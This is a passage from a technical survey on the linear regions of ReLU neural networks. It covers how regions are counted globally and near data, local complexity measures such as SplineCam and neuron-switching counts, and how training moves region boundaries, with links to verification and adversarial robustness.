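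Some of the reported proofs may be wrong. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but it received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. A false proof on the transformer benchmark would probably go unnoticed, because the designers had removed inputs for which an attack found a counterexample. Rounding can also make a proof unreliable, since many verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic on real numbers, while the deployed network computes with limited precision. A prediction very close to the decision boundary can therefore depend on the software that runs the network.

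Even the best verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs out of time on some images when the networks were trained for certification. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such convolutional networks, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN left 4.99% of the 60,000 cases unresolved. For CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, it certified 66.04% of images for the standard network and timed out on 6.58%. For a wider version, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. Since the images that timed out may or may not be robust, the true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. The wider network may therefore be the more robust of the two, even though its certified share is almost six percentage points lower.

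## How are regions counted, over the whole input space and near the data?

An exact robustness check slows down as more region boundaries cross the ball of allowed perturbations, so it would help to know how many do. Researchers first counted regions over the whole input space to explain why deep networks can represent more complicated functions than shallow ones. Work on robustness instead needs counts near data points. These are harder to define, and the two main local measures can give conflicting results for the same network.

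### Counting over the whole input space

With one hidden layer, the boundaries are n hyperplanes in a d-dimensional input space. Two lines in a plane make at most four regions. A third line crosses the first two at two points, which divide it into three pieces, and each piece cuts an existing region in two, so the total rises to seven. The same step works in any dimension, because a new hyperplane adds one region for every piece into which the old ones divide it. Repeating the step gives a formula that Zaslavsky published in 1975 for the largest possible number of regions:

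C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Ten lines in a plane make at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions. Hyperplanes reach the maximum when they are in general position, meaning that a small nudge doesn't change the number of regions, and random hyperplanes almost always are. If n is no larger than d, the formula gives 2ⁿ, so every on/off pattern occurs somewhere. A single layer of 100 neurons that takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can therefore have about 10³⁰ regions.

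Depth can multiply regions much faster. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain this by comparing a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper: whatever the next layer draws on the folded sheet appears once on every layer of paper. With one input between 0 and 1, two neurons can compute the tent function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A second pair of neurons that applies the same function to this output runs through the whole tent twice, which makes four linear pieces. Ten such layers use 20 neurons and make 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 neurons in a single layer make at most 21. For L layers of width n and d inputs, Montúfar and colleagues prove that some choice of weights gives at least

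⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)]

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. This number grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

As for upper bounds, N neurons have 2^N on/off patterns, so there can't be more regions than that. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, tightened this bound by using the fact that a neuron that is off passes nothing on. If only two neurons of a layer are on, its output varies in at most two directions, and no later layer can restore the lost ones. Their bound is a sum of products

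C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L),

where nₖ is the width of layer k and jₖ is, roughly, the number of its neurons that are off. Each j can be at most the input dimension, the width of its own layer, and the number of neurons left on in every earlier layer. In the seven-region network from earlier, with two neurons in the first layer and one in the second, j₁ = 0 contributes 2, j₁ = 1 contributes 4 and j₁ = 2 contributes 1. The total is 7, so the bound is exact here, while 2^N gives 8 because it includes the pattern that never occurs.

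The bound implies that a narrow early layer limits how finely all later layers can divide the space. It also implies that the advantage of depth reverses when the input has at least as many dimensions as the network has neurons, so that one wide layer can make more regions than the same number of neurons split equally among several layers. Serra and colleagues also used a mixed-integer program to count regions exactly in MNIST networks with two hidden layers and 22 neurons in total. In these networks, the number of regions seemed to correlate with accuracy as long as neither layer was very narrow. Exact counting over the whole input space has not been practical for networks of ordinary size.

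All these bounds concern the best possible weights, and typical weights give far fewer regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove that in a randomly initialised network the average number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of neurons, however the neurons are divided into layers. In their MNIST networks, the number of regions along a line through the origin and a training image was close to the number of neurons. For there to be many more regions, a typical neuron would have to switch on and off repeatedly along the line. Its pre-activation would need very large gradients or many small oscillations around zero, which random weights rarely produce.

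The second 2019 paper by Hanin and Rolnick, the one on activation patterns, extends this to more dimensions. It bounds the average number of regions per unit volume by (TN)^d/d!, where T is a constant that doesn't depend directly on depth. On planes through the origin and two MNIST training images they counted about N²/2 regions, nearly the same as for a single layer with N neurons. The number stayed in that range during training, even when they gave the network random labels to memorise. For two inputs and 30 neurons, the figures compare as follows:

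| Network | Regions |
|---|---|
| One layer of 30 neurons, general position | 466 |
| Three layers of 10, best possible weights | between 72,576 and 175,616 |
| Three layers of 10, typical weights | about 450 |

(The range in the middle row comes from the lower and upper bounds of Serra and colleagues.)

Montúfar and colleagues anticipated the objection that their weights are special. A region with positive volume survives any small enough change to the weights, they pointed out, so random weights have some chance of producing just as many regions, though perhaps a very small one. Hanin and Rolnick show how small the allowed change can be, using a sawtooth function that has 2ⁿ teeth and needs only 3n + 4 neurons. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases removes most of the teeth.

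### Why the total is a poor guide to robustness

A global count is one number for the whole network, but robustness varies between inputs. In the seven-region network, the points (1.5, 0.75) and (2, 1.9) share a region, but the first is about seven times as far from the region's edge. Most regions of a large network contain no data. The 60,000 training images of MNIST can occupy at most 60,000 of the 10³⁰ regions that 100 neurons can create, and we can't tell from the total where the others are.

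Hanin and Rolnick showed theoretically that the average distance from a random input to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by N, the number of neurons. In their experiments, it stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N. They suggest this distance as a rough lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, since two inputs closer than that probably share a region. With 200 neurons, the bound is only 0.002 to 0.0075, hundreds of times less than the distance of 2.8 that an MNIST digit moves when every pixel changes by 0.1.

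Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* that neighbouring regions of a large network may have almost the same slope, in which case the boundary between them hardly matters. This objection applies to local counts as well. For example, the earlier network with a thousand small kinks is nearly a straight line between 0 and 1, while ReLU(x − 0.5) has only two regions on the same interval but bends sharply where they meet.

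As an alternative to counting, Gamba and colleagues measure how far the network departs from a straight line between two inputs. If the path from x₀ to x₁ has length ℓ and t runs from 0 to 1 along it, the absolute deviation of one output f is

ℓ × ∫ |f(x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀)) − [(1 − t) f(x₀) + t f(x₁)]| dt.

On the interval from 0 to 1, the thousand-kink network scores about 0.008 and ReLU(x − 0.5) scores 0.125. By this measure, ReLU(x − 0.5) is about fifteen times as nonlinear, even though it has only two regions.

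To compare the two approaches on real networks, Gamba and colleagues took CIFAR-10 images, shifted each one around a circle with a radius of four pixels, and joined eight of the shifted copies with straight lines to form a closed path. They followed 1,024 of these paths region by region. Earlier studies had sampled evenly spaced points and could miss small regions. Gamba and colleagues computed the distance to the next boundary at every step and jumped just past it, which found every region whose length along the path exceeded a chosen minimum of one millionth.

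The number of regions along a path was almost unrelated to the path's absolute deviation, with a rank correlation between −0.15 and 0.27 in all their settings. When they corrupted 20% of the training labels, which should force a network to learn a more irregular function, absolute deviation rose on every path in both architectures they tested. The number of regions rose on 95% of the paths in a residual network but fell on all of them in a VGG-style convolutional network. When they trained residual networks of increasing width on partly mislabelled images, the number of regions grew with width, while absolute deviation peaked at the width where the network could first fit all the labels and then fell along with the test error.

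This is good evidence that counts are a poor measure of nonlinearity, at least along these paths. But absolute deviation doesn't measure robustness, since a linear classifier has an absolute deviation of zero even when it is steep and an attack can easily flip its prediction. Of the terms in the safe radius m/(s + J) derived earlier, absolute deviation is related only to J, the change in slope nearby, and not to the margin m or the slope s at the input.

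### An exact map of a two-dimensional slice

The most direct way to see the regions near an input is to draw them. *SplineCam* does this on a polygon in the input space, usually part of the plane through three images.

On that plane, each first-layer boundary is a straight line. The algorithm computes where the lines cross one another and the edges of the polygon, sorts the crossings along each line, and joins neighbours. The result is a graph whose faces are the first-layer regions. To find the faces, the algorithm starts from an edge and searches for the shortest way around back to its beginning. It may use each interior edge twice, once for the region on either side. Inside each region, the network up to that point is a known affine map Ax + c, so the boundary of a second-layer neuron with weights w and bias b is the line

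w·(Ax + c) + b = 0.

The algorithm cuts every region along the lines that pass through it, then repeats this for each later layer. It finds the decision boundary from the final output in the same way.

In the worst case, n lines that cross a polygon divide it into on the order of n² regions, and the algorithm's running time grows at the same rate. For an untrained layer of 1,000 neurons with 8,002 inputs, it found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For a VGG16 network with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. It gives the positions of the boundaries and the slopes on either side exactly, up to rounding, so one can calculate how much the slope changes at each boundary.

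The restriction to two dimensions is a serious limitation for studying robustness, because an adversary can perturb the input in directions outside the plane. Boundaries also look farther away in the slice than they are. The distance to a boundary is inversely proportional to the length of the neuron's gradient, and within the slice only the part of the gradient that lies in the plane counts. For a gradient that points in a random direction among 784 dimensions, that part is about a twentieth of the full length, so the boundary would appear about twenty times too far away. Gradients in trained networks and planes through training images aren't random, so the factor may differ, but the slice never makes a boundary look closer than it is. Balestriero and colleagues leave the efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices to future research. Qi and colleagues count regions exactly in small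 ℓ∞ windows around data points, for their study of batch normalisation.

### Counting the neurons that switch near a point

Humayun and colleagues wanted a measure cheap enough to repeat throughout training. They gave up exact regions and counted neurons. Their version of local complexity (LC) estimates how many neurons have a boundary that passes through a small neighbourhood of an input x. The steps are these:

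1. Choose P random directions v₁, …, v_P that are perpendicular to one another and have length 1.
2. Form the 2P points x + r vₚ and x − r vₚ. They are the corners of a cross-polytope, a shape that is a square for P = 2 and an octahedron for P = 3.
3. Compute the first layer's pre-activations at all the corners, and count the neurons whose sign is not the same at every corner.
4. Apply the ReLUs, pass the corners on to the next layer, and count again. Repeat this for all layers.

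Adding the counts from each layer gives the total for the network. By default, Humayun and colleagues use r = 0.005 and P = 25, which gives 50 corners per input. For a residual network on a small set of ImageNet classes, they reduce r to 0.0001. They average the total over about a thousand training images and do the same for test images and random points. For one network trained on the full ImageNet dataset, the calculation for 1,000 images took about 28 seconds on a single graphics card.

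In the first layer, the count is exact for the chosen neighbourhood. Each pre-activation is an affine function there, so its largest and smallest values over the cross-polytope occur at corners, and the neuron's boundary passes through if and only if the pre-activation has different signs at two corners. In later layers, the method replaces the true image of the neighbourhood with the convex hull of the corners' images (the smallest convex shape that contains them). If earlier ReLUs switch within the neighbourhood, the true image is bent and the two shapes differ.

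The method can miss a neuron whose boundary enters the neighbourhood, but it can't report one whose boundary doesn't. The pre-activations at the corners are exact in every layer, and a continuous function that is positive at one corner and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them.

Both the method and its main weakness show up at the point (1.6, 0.5) of the seven-region network. All three neurons are on there. The boundary of neuron 3 is 0.6 away, and those of neurons 1 and 2 are each 0.78 away. Let P = 2, let the two directions be the diagonals, and let r = 0.99, which puts the corners at round coordinates:

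| Corner | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.3, 1.2) | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| (2.3, −0.2) | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| (0.9, 1.2) | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| (0.9, −0.2) | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 change sign between corners and neuron 3 doesn't, so the count is 2. But this misses the boundary nearest to the input, that of neuron 3, which crosses the square along the line x₁ = 1. At (0.95, 0.5), for example, z₃ = −0.1. The first layer maps the two left-hand corners to (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.1), and neuron 3 is on along the whole segment between those images. The point (0.95, 0.5) maps to (0.45, 0.45), which is outside the convex hull of the corners' images.

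The result also depends on the random directions and on r. With directions along the two axes, the same point gives different numbers:

| Radius r | Boundaries closer than r | Count, axis directions | Count, diagonal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Averaging over many inputs and directions evens out some of this variation, but it can't fix the problem in the first row. There, the count is correctly zero because no region boundary is closer than 0.5, but the decision boundary, at x₁ = 1.25, is only 0.35 away. The output has no ReLU, so the count doesn't include the decision boundary.

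To find out when distortion becomes serious, Humayun and colleagues treated the corners as a graph and measured its eccentricity, the largest shortest-path distance from a corner to any other, after each layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Eccentricity changed almost exponentially with depth for large neighbourhoods but only slightly for r of 0.014 or less, which supports their choice of 0.005 for that network. They also compared the method with SplineCam at 20 stages of training a three-layer MNIST network, with r = 0.001 and 500 training images. The two curves rose and fell together, which supports using the count to follow a trend but does not show that the two methods give the same counts.

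A small r reduces distortion but limits the count to the immediate surroundings of the data. In 784 dimensions, 25 random directions cover little of the space around an image. If a neuron's gradient also points in a random direction, a cross-polytope with r = 0.005 usually reaches the neuron's boundary only when that boundary is within about 0.0004 of the image. The smallest attack in the same study can change each pixel by up to 0.03, which is an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.84 on an MNIST image. An attack therefore passes through many regions that the count doesn't include.

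Humayun and colleagues report that the count mostly changes in a similar way during training whether the radius r is large or small. One exception is their shallowest MNIST network, where the count around training images falls late in training when r is large but not when r is small. A claim that boundaries have moved away from the data is therefore incomplete unless it states the radius.

### Boundary area under random bias shifts

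*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) also uses the name "local complexity", but for a different quantity. That quantity builds on a measure from Hanin and Rolnick's first paper, the total area of the region boundaries in a part of the input space divided by the volume of that part. ("Area" here means length if there are two inputs and the higher-dimensional equivalent if there are more than three.) With a single input, the boundaries are points, and the measure is the number of them per unit length.

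This ratio isn't useful at a single input, because a small enough ball around a typical point contains no boundary. Patel and Montúfar therefore add independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each bias, and divide the expected boundary area in a ball around x by the ball's volume. The density at x is the limit of this ratio as the ball shrinks, and the LC of the network is the average density over the data. They add noise only to the biases because that moves boundaries without turning them, and they report qualitatively similar results when they also add noise to the weights.

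For a network with one output, they derive the formula

LC ≈ Σᵢ E[ ‖∇gᵢ(x)‖ × ρᵢ(gᵢ(x)) × 1ᵢ(x) ].

The sum runs over all hidden neurons, and the average E is over data points x and the random shifts. The term gᵢ(x) is the weighted sum of neuron i's inputs, without its bias. Patel and Montúfar subtract biases instead of adding them, so neuron i switches where gᵢ(x) equals its bias.

The middle factor, ρᵢ(gᵢ(x)), is the probability density of the shifted bias at the value that would put the neuron's boundary on x. It is large when the neuron is within about σ of switching and falls off quickly beyond that.

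Dividing a shift in the bias by the gradient length ‖∇gᵢ(x)‖ gives the distance the boundary moves in the input space. If the weighted sum changes by 2 per unit of distance, shifting the bias by 0.1 moves the boundary by 0.05. Random shifts therefore spread the boundary over a strip whose width is proportional to σ/‖∇gᵢ‖. A steeper neuron has a narrower strip with a correspondingly higher density inside it.

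The last factor, 1ᵢ(x), is 1 if neuron i is "good" at x and 0 otherwise. A neuron is good if at least one chain of active neurons leads from it to the output. At (0.9, 0.5) in the seven-region network, neuron 3 is off, so neurons 1 and 2 can switch without affecting the output. For small σ the density leaves them out, while the count of Humayun and colleagues would include them.

At the point (2, 1.9), neuron 2 has a pre-activation of 0.1 and a gradient of length √2, so its boundary is 0.07 away. With σ = 0.1, the neuron contributes 2.42 × √2 ≈ 3.4 to the density. With σ = 0.01, it contributes practically nothing, because a shift of 0.1 would be ten standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, the blurred boundary is so wide that the contribution falls to 1.1. So σ plays the same role here as r does in the count, and comparisons between networks only make sense at a fixed σ.

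Even with σ fixed, Patel and Montúfar's density depends on the weights as well as the function. *SplineCam* notes that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged. The boundaries and the signs that Humayun and colleagues count also stay the same. But if the constant is 10, the size of neuron 2's pre-activation at (2, 1.9) rises from 0.1 to 1.0, and for σ = 0.1 its contribution to the density drops from 3.4 to practically nothing. A fall in the density during training could therefore come from boundaries moving away or from weights changing scale.

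The density of regions is much easier to analyze mathematically than a count, and Patel and Montúfar use it to prove theorems relating the arrangement of regions to how much the output varies over the data.

### The missing factor: how much the slope changes

Crossing the boundary of neuron j changes the slope of the margin by uⱼvⱼ, where uⱼ is the weight of the neuron's output on the margin and vⱼ is the gradient of its pre-activation. Humayun and colleagues count each boundary as 1, regardless of either factor. Patel and Montúfar's density includes the length of vⱼ, which is the gradient length in their formula. It depends on uⱼ only through whether an active path connects the neuron to the output, so a neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.001 contributes as much as an otherwise identical one with a weight of 1,000.

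The output of the seven-region network is ReLU(z₃) − 0.5. If we replace it with w × ReLU(z₃) − 0.5, for any positive w, all region boundaries stay in place and neither measure changes at any input. But the distance from (1.6, 0.5) to the decision boundary is 0.1 for w = 0.5, 0.35 for w = 1 and 0.575 for w = 10. Networks with the same local complexity at an input can therefore differ by a factor of almost six in that input's distance to the decision boundary.

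Conversely, if ReluSplitter, the rewriting program from the verification competition, puts its extra boundaries close to the data, both local measures go up even though the function stays the same. Neither measure distinguishes a network that is only harder to verify from one that is less robust, so experiments that use them have to report robust accuracy separately.

### Counting only the regions that contain data

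Gamba and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that future counts should give redundant regions less weight. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) does something close to this, though its aim is to measure how much information a network's layers carry about an input's class. It considers only regions that contain data. To find them, it runs each example through the network once, records the activation pattern and groups examples with identical patterns. N examples form at most N groups, however many regions the network has, and the calculation takes little more time than ordinary use of the network.

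Occupancy is the number of occupied regions divided by the number of examples, N. If it is low, many examples share a region, and the region an example falls in may reveal its class. If it is close to 1, nearly every example has its own region. The region then identifies the example, and therefore its label, even if the network has learned nothing. The paper finds that occupancy is close to 1 in typical networks, even at modest depth.

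Its remedy is to merge regions with nearly equal slopes. Two regions count as one if the same neurons are on in the last layer considered and the size of the difference between their slope matrices, divided by the matrices' average size, is at most a tolerance ε. A matrix's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The useful range for ε is 0.2 to 0.5, and above 1 most regions merge. The fraction of regions left after merging indicates how many of the different activation patterns represent nearly the same linear function.

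Merging answers the objection that boundaries where the slope barely changes shouldn't count. But it doesn't measure how far an image is from the nearest boundary, which matters for robustness. The number of images in a region doesn't determine this distance, so an image can share its region with a hundred others and still lie right at the edge. Merging also compares only regions that contain examples, and an adversarial perturbation can move an image into a region that contains none.

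## What does training do to the arrangement of regions?

Training adjusts a network's weights and biases in small steps, and almost every adjustment moves some region boundaries. In the seven-region network, raising neuron 1's bias from −1 to −0.9 moves that neuron's boundary from x₁ + x₂ = 1 to x₁ + x₂ = 0.9. Because neuron 3 takes neuron 1's output as an input, its boundary also moves, from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 0.95 where neurons 1 and 2 are both on. Changing a first-layer weight can rotate a boundary as well as shift it.

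Total counts are a poor way to detect this movement. The number of regions formed by lines in general position depends only on how many lines there are, so a network with two inputs and one hidden layer can move all its boundaries without changing the count. In deeper MNIST networks, Hanin and Rolnick did find a small but consistent pattern. The number of regions along a line fell slightly early in training and then rose again, while the distance from an input to the nearest boundary grew quickly and then shrank more slowly. They speculate that a network first learns simple patterns shared by many examples, which allows large regions, and later fits individual examples with smaller ones.

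In their other 2019 paper, Hanin and Rolnick tested the second half of that idea on a pure memorisation task. They trained a network of 96 neurons for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on random points in a plane with random labels. The number of regions rose, and it rose further when there was more to memorise, until the task became too hard and training failed. At every learning rate they tried, the count stayed within a small multiple of its starting value.

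### Near the data and away from it

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, studied where the boundaries are after training. They trained an MNIST network until it classified every training image correctly, then measured how often neurons switched and the size of the Jacobian of the class probabilities along three ellipses in the input space. One ellipse passed through three training images of different digits, one through three images of the same digit, and one through random locations. Both measures dropped near the training images and stayed level along the random ellipse. They also drew the last hidden layer's boundaries on a plane through three training images. After training, the images lay in areas with few boundaries.

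The drop in the Jacobian is weaker evidence than the drop in switching, because the Jacobian measures changes in class probabilities. These come from a softmax, which flattens out when the network is confident. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p is the slope of the margin multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the Jacobian can be 250 times smaller at a confidently classified image even if the margin has the same slope.

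Hanin and Rolnick did not find the same contrast in their networks, where the distance to the nearest boundary behaved similarly for training images, test images and random points. They note that their drawings also look different from earlier ones, perhaps partly because they used ReLU and the earlier work used ReLU6. ReLU6 caps a neuron's output at 6, which gives each neuron a second switching point. The measures also differ, and the nearest of several hundred boundaries can be close to an image even when few others are.

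Novak and colleagues trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in one setting, then counted how often a path through slightly shifted copies of an image crossed from one linear region to another. The path generally crossed less often when the network had been trained on correct labels instead of random ones, or on images that included shifted copies.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the shape of individual regions. Their MNIST networks had three layers of 1,024 neurons and test accuracies between 97.5% and 98.3%. For each region, they solved an optimisation problem with 4,640 constraints to find the radius of the largest ball that fits inside. They compared regions containing test images with regions at the decision boundary, which they found by moving from a test image towards the average image of another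 class until the prediction changed. The boundary regions were usually narrower. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made them narrower still, and batch normalisation made regions smaller overall.

They also examined the regions where PGD attacks cross the decision boundary. The widths of these regions were closer to those of regions around test images than to those of regions on the way to another class's average image. Regions can therefore be small along one part of the decision boundary without being small where an attack crosses it.

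A narrow region can still be very long. Zhang and Wu searched each test image's region for the point that looked most like each class. For the plain networks, the farthest of these points was on average about 24 to 26 away from the image in ℓ2 distance. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so opposite corners of the input space are 56 apart. A single region contained points from 8.8 classes on average when the learning rate was 0.0001, but only 1.1 when it was 0.001. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy, so little can be inferred from accuracy about how a network arranges its regions.

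### When boundaries stay where they started

Under some conditions, training hardly moves the boundaries, even though many tiny changes to the parameters add up to a large change in the output. Suppose 10,000 neurons are on at some input and each has an outgoing weight of 1. If training raises every neuron's bias by 0.0001, the output rises by 1, which could be enough to change the prediction. But the boundary of a neuron that computed ReLU(x − 0.5) moves only from 0.5 to 0.4999.

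Lazy training is typical of very wide networks with suitably scaled initial weights. The network behaves nearly as a linear function of its weights, and training mostly changes the affine maps on regions that were there from the start. Patel and Montúfar contrast this with the active regime, in which neurons change enough to learn new features of the data. Earlier studies of the active regime found that region boundaries moved a great deal, and in some cases that training favoured functions with only a few linear pieces. Accounts of how training rearranges regions therefore apply only outside the lazy regime.

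### Three phases of local complexity

Humayun and colleagues followed the arrangement near data for much longer than earlier studies had. They tracked their neuron count around training images, test images and random points. They trained with the Adam optimiser and, in their main experiments, without batch normalisation.

| Network | Training data | Course of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers, width 200 | 1,000 MNIST digits | second fall from about step 10,000 of 100,000 |
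| Convolutional, 5 convolutional and 2 linear layers | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | clear fall, rise and fall |
| ResNet18, a residual network | CIFAR-10 | late fall after test accuracy levels off |
| ResNet18 | Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet | very high peak during the rise |
| GPT-style transformer, 12 layers | Shakespeare's text, one character at a time | near its peak at step 197, in its second fall at step 372,759 |

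In the first phase, the region count falls soon after initialisation. This fall depends on the initial weights, and it disappeared when Humayun and colleagues multiplied those of an MNIST network by eight. In narrow networks the count starts so low that the fall is hard to see.

In the second phase the count rises, generally until the network fits its training data. For fully connected networks on MNIST, the rise is sharp around training images and much weaker around test images and random points. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, training and test images have almost the same count throughout. Giving an MNIST network more randomly labelled images makes this phase longer, which supports the idea that the rise has to do with fitting individual examples. But training and test accuracy on MNIST already peak during the first fall, before most of the rise, so the rise can't be only a matter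 of classifying the training images correctly. It may have more to do with increasing the margins, since the loss can keep falling after accuracy has stopped improving.

In the third phase, which Humayun and colleagues call region migration, the number of linear regions around training and test images falls again as boundaries move away from them. The number can end up lower around training images than around test images. Robust accuracy also rises during this phase in their experiments.

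The fall and rise that Hanin and Rolnick observed look like the first two phases, and they may have stopped training too early to see the third. They trained on MNIST for 20 epochs in batches of 128, or about 9,400 steps, while the second fall in the small MNIST network began at around 10,000. The comparison is rough because Humayun and colleagues trained that network on 1,000 images instead of 60,000, and had used each image about 2,000 times before the second fall began.

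Patel and Montúfar report a similar decline late in training in their measure, the density of boundaries under random bias shifts. Their result is useful support because the two measures have different weaknesses.

### Where the boundaries go

In the MNIST experiments, the number of boundaries fell not only around the images but also around points drawn at random from the whole range of pixel values. Humayun and colleagues found this perplexing. If the boundaries had simply moved away from the images, one might expect more of them elsewhere. The count covers only tiny neighbourhoods, so the boundaries could have left the space altogether or gathered in places that weren't close to any sampled point.

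SplineCam drew the exact partition on planes through three training images at different stages of training. Late in training, a dense band of region boundaries surrounded the decision boundary, and the images lay in larger regions. In the network with enlarged initial weights, two windows near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions at step 95,381, while two windows of the same area farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

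The windows near the decision boundary have about 2.7 to 3.8 times as many regions as the others, but these ratios overstate the difference in the number of boundaries. The number of regions created by randomly crossing lines grows roughly with the square of the number of lines, so the windows near the decision boundary may have only about 1.6 to 2 times as many boundaries. Each MNIST slice is also only a plane in a 784-dimensional input space. The slices are good evidence that boundaries gather near the decision boundary, but they can't show that this accounts for the whole fall at random points.

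A network with one input is enough to show what such a move does to the function. Take

f(x) = ReLU(kx + 1) − ReLU(kx − 1) − 1,

with one training example at x = −1 and another, from the other class, at x = 1. The output is −1 to the left of −1/k and 1 to the right of 1/k, and between them it rises with slope k. If training increases k from 2 to 10, the region boundaries move from ±0.5 to ±0.1. The function is flat at both examples and becomes steeper at the decision boundary, x = 0. The decision boundary itself doesn't move, so both examples are exactly as far from it as before.

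In the slices, as regions gather around the decision boundary, the slope there becomes the largest, so the function changes sharply from one class to the other. In the network with enlarged initial weights, the concentration of region boundaries rose and fell periodically instead of changing steadily. Neurons in deeper layers contribute more of the region boundaries near the decision boundary than those in early layers, whose boundaries have fewer places to bend. First-layer boundaries are straight, so they can't follow a curved decision boundary.

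For the transformer, the small neighbourhoods lie in the space of token embeddings. Humayun and colleagues mapped the count for each of the 12 layers on a plane through three training points. At step 197 the count was high, especially near the points. By step 372,759 the high values lay farther from the points, most clearly in the deeper layers. The transformer's neurons use GELU, which has no exact region boundaries, so this means that the places where the neurons' outputs bend most have moved away from the data.

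Humayun and colleagues argue that linear regions end up concentrated near the decision boundary because a classifier's output changes most abruptly there. A function made of linear pieces needs more of them where its output changes abruptly. This reasoning applies equally at every stage of training, and they say they don't know why the network first gathers region boundaries around its training data and only later removes them. They also leave open whether optimisers other than Adam produce the same phases. Later theoretical work has looked for reasons why training should reduce the density of regions near data.

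A count over a whole area can miss region migration completely. Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons for 50,000 epochs on random points in a square, with random binary labels. They counted the regions at intervals:

| Training points | Start | Epoch 10 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 50,000 |
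|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 925 | 1,176 | 1,749 | 2,455 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 992 | 1,244 | 2,195 | 3,138 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 834 | 325 | 143 | 605 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 873 | 79 | 80 | 35 |

The early dip appears in every row. With 200 or 1,000 points, the total then keeps growing, with no lasting late fall even after about 350,000 steps on 200 points. This is compatible with the MNIST results, because boundaries that move from the data to the decision boundary stay inside the square and still add to the total. Random labels also put the decision boundary close to many of the points, which leaves the region boundaries little room to move away from the data.

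With 5,000 points or more, the network failed to fit the labels and lost most of its regions. Qi and Wei think the data exceeded the network's capacity. However, Hanin and Rolnick trained a network of the same shape on 5,000 such points at the same learning rate, apparently without a collapse. They used larger batches, so the training settings may partly explain the collapse that Qi and Wei saw.

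### Reinforcement learning and learning without labels

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy chooses actions and learns from rewards. Its inputs are the states it encounters, so its data change as its behaviour changes. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained policies to move four simulated bodies. They expected regions to become denser along frequently visited paths, since smaller regions would allow finer control. To measure density, they counted the boundary crossings along a path exactly and divided the count by the path's length and the number of neurons.

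For the running HalfCheetah body, the number of crossings along a fixed path from the final policy rose gradually by about 50% during training. Along the current policy's own path, the number of crossings also rose, but the path's length grew faster, so the density of crossings fell. This fall therefore comes from a change in the policy's path, whereas the late fall in Humayun and colleagues' experiments occurs around fixed images. The reinforcement-learning policies also output continuous actions, so they have no decision boundary where region boundaries could gather.

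Self-supervised methods train a network without labels to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops. Contrastive methods also push the representations of different images apart, while self-distillation methods don't. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained networks with both types of method for 100 epochs, alongside networks that used labels. They used SplineCam to count regions on a plane through three images from different classes.

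With labels, the number of regions dipped slightly, rose rapidly and then declined slowly from about epoch 20. The self-supervised networks had a more marked early fall. Afterwards, contrastive training steadily added regions, whereas self-distillation added a few and then slowly merged them. The final counts on MNIST were:

| Method | Type | Accuracy | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | with labels | 88.0% | 12,817 |
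| SupCon | contrastive, with labels | 85.6% | 11,349 |
| SimCLR | contrastive, no labels | 83.5% | 4,297 |
| MoCo | contrastive, no labels | 66.4% | 8,731 |
| SimSiam | self-distillation | 79.2% | 3,653 |
| BYOL | self-distillation | 67.7% | 3,730 |

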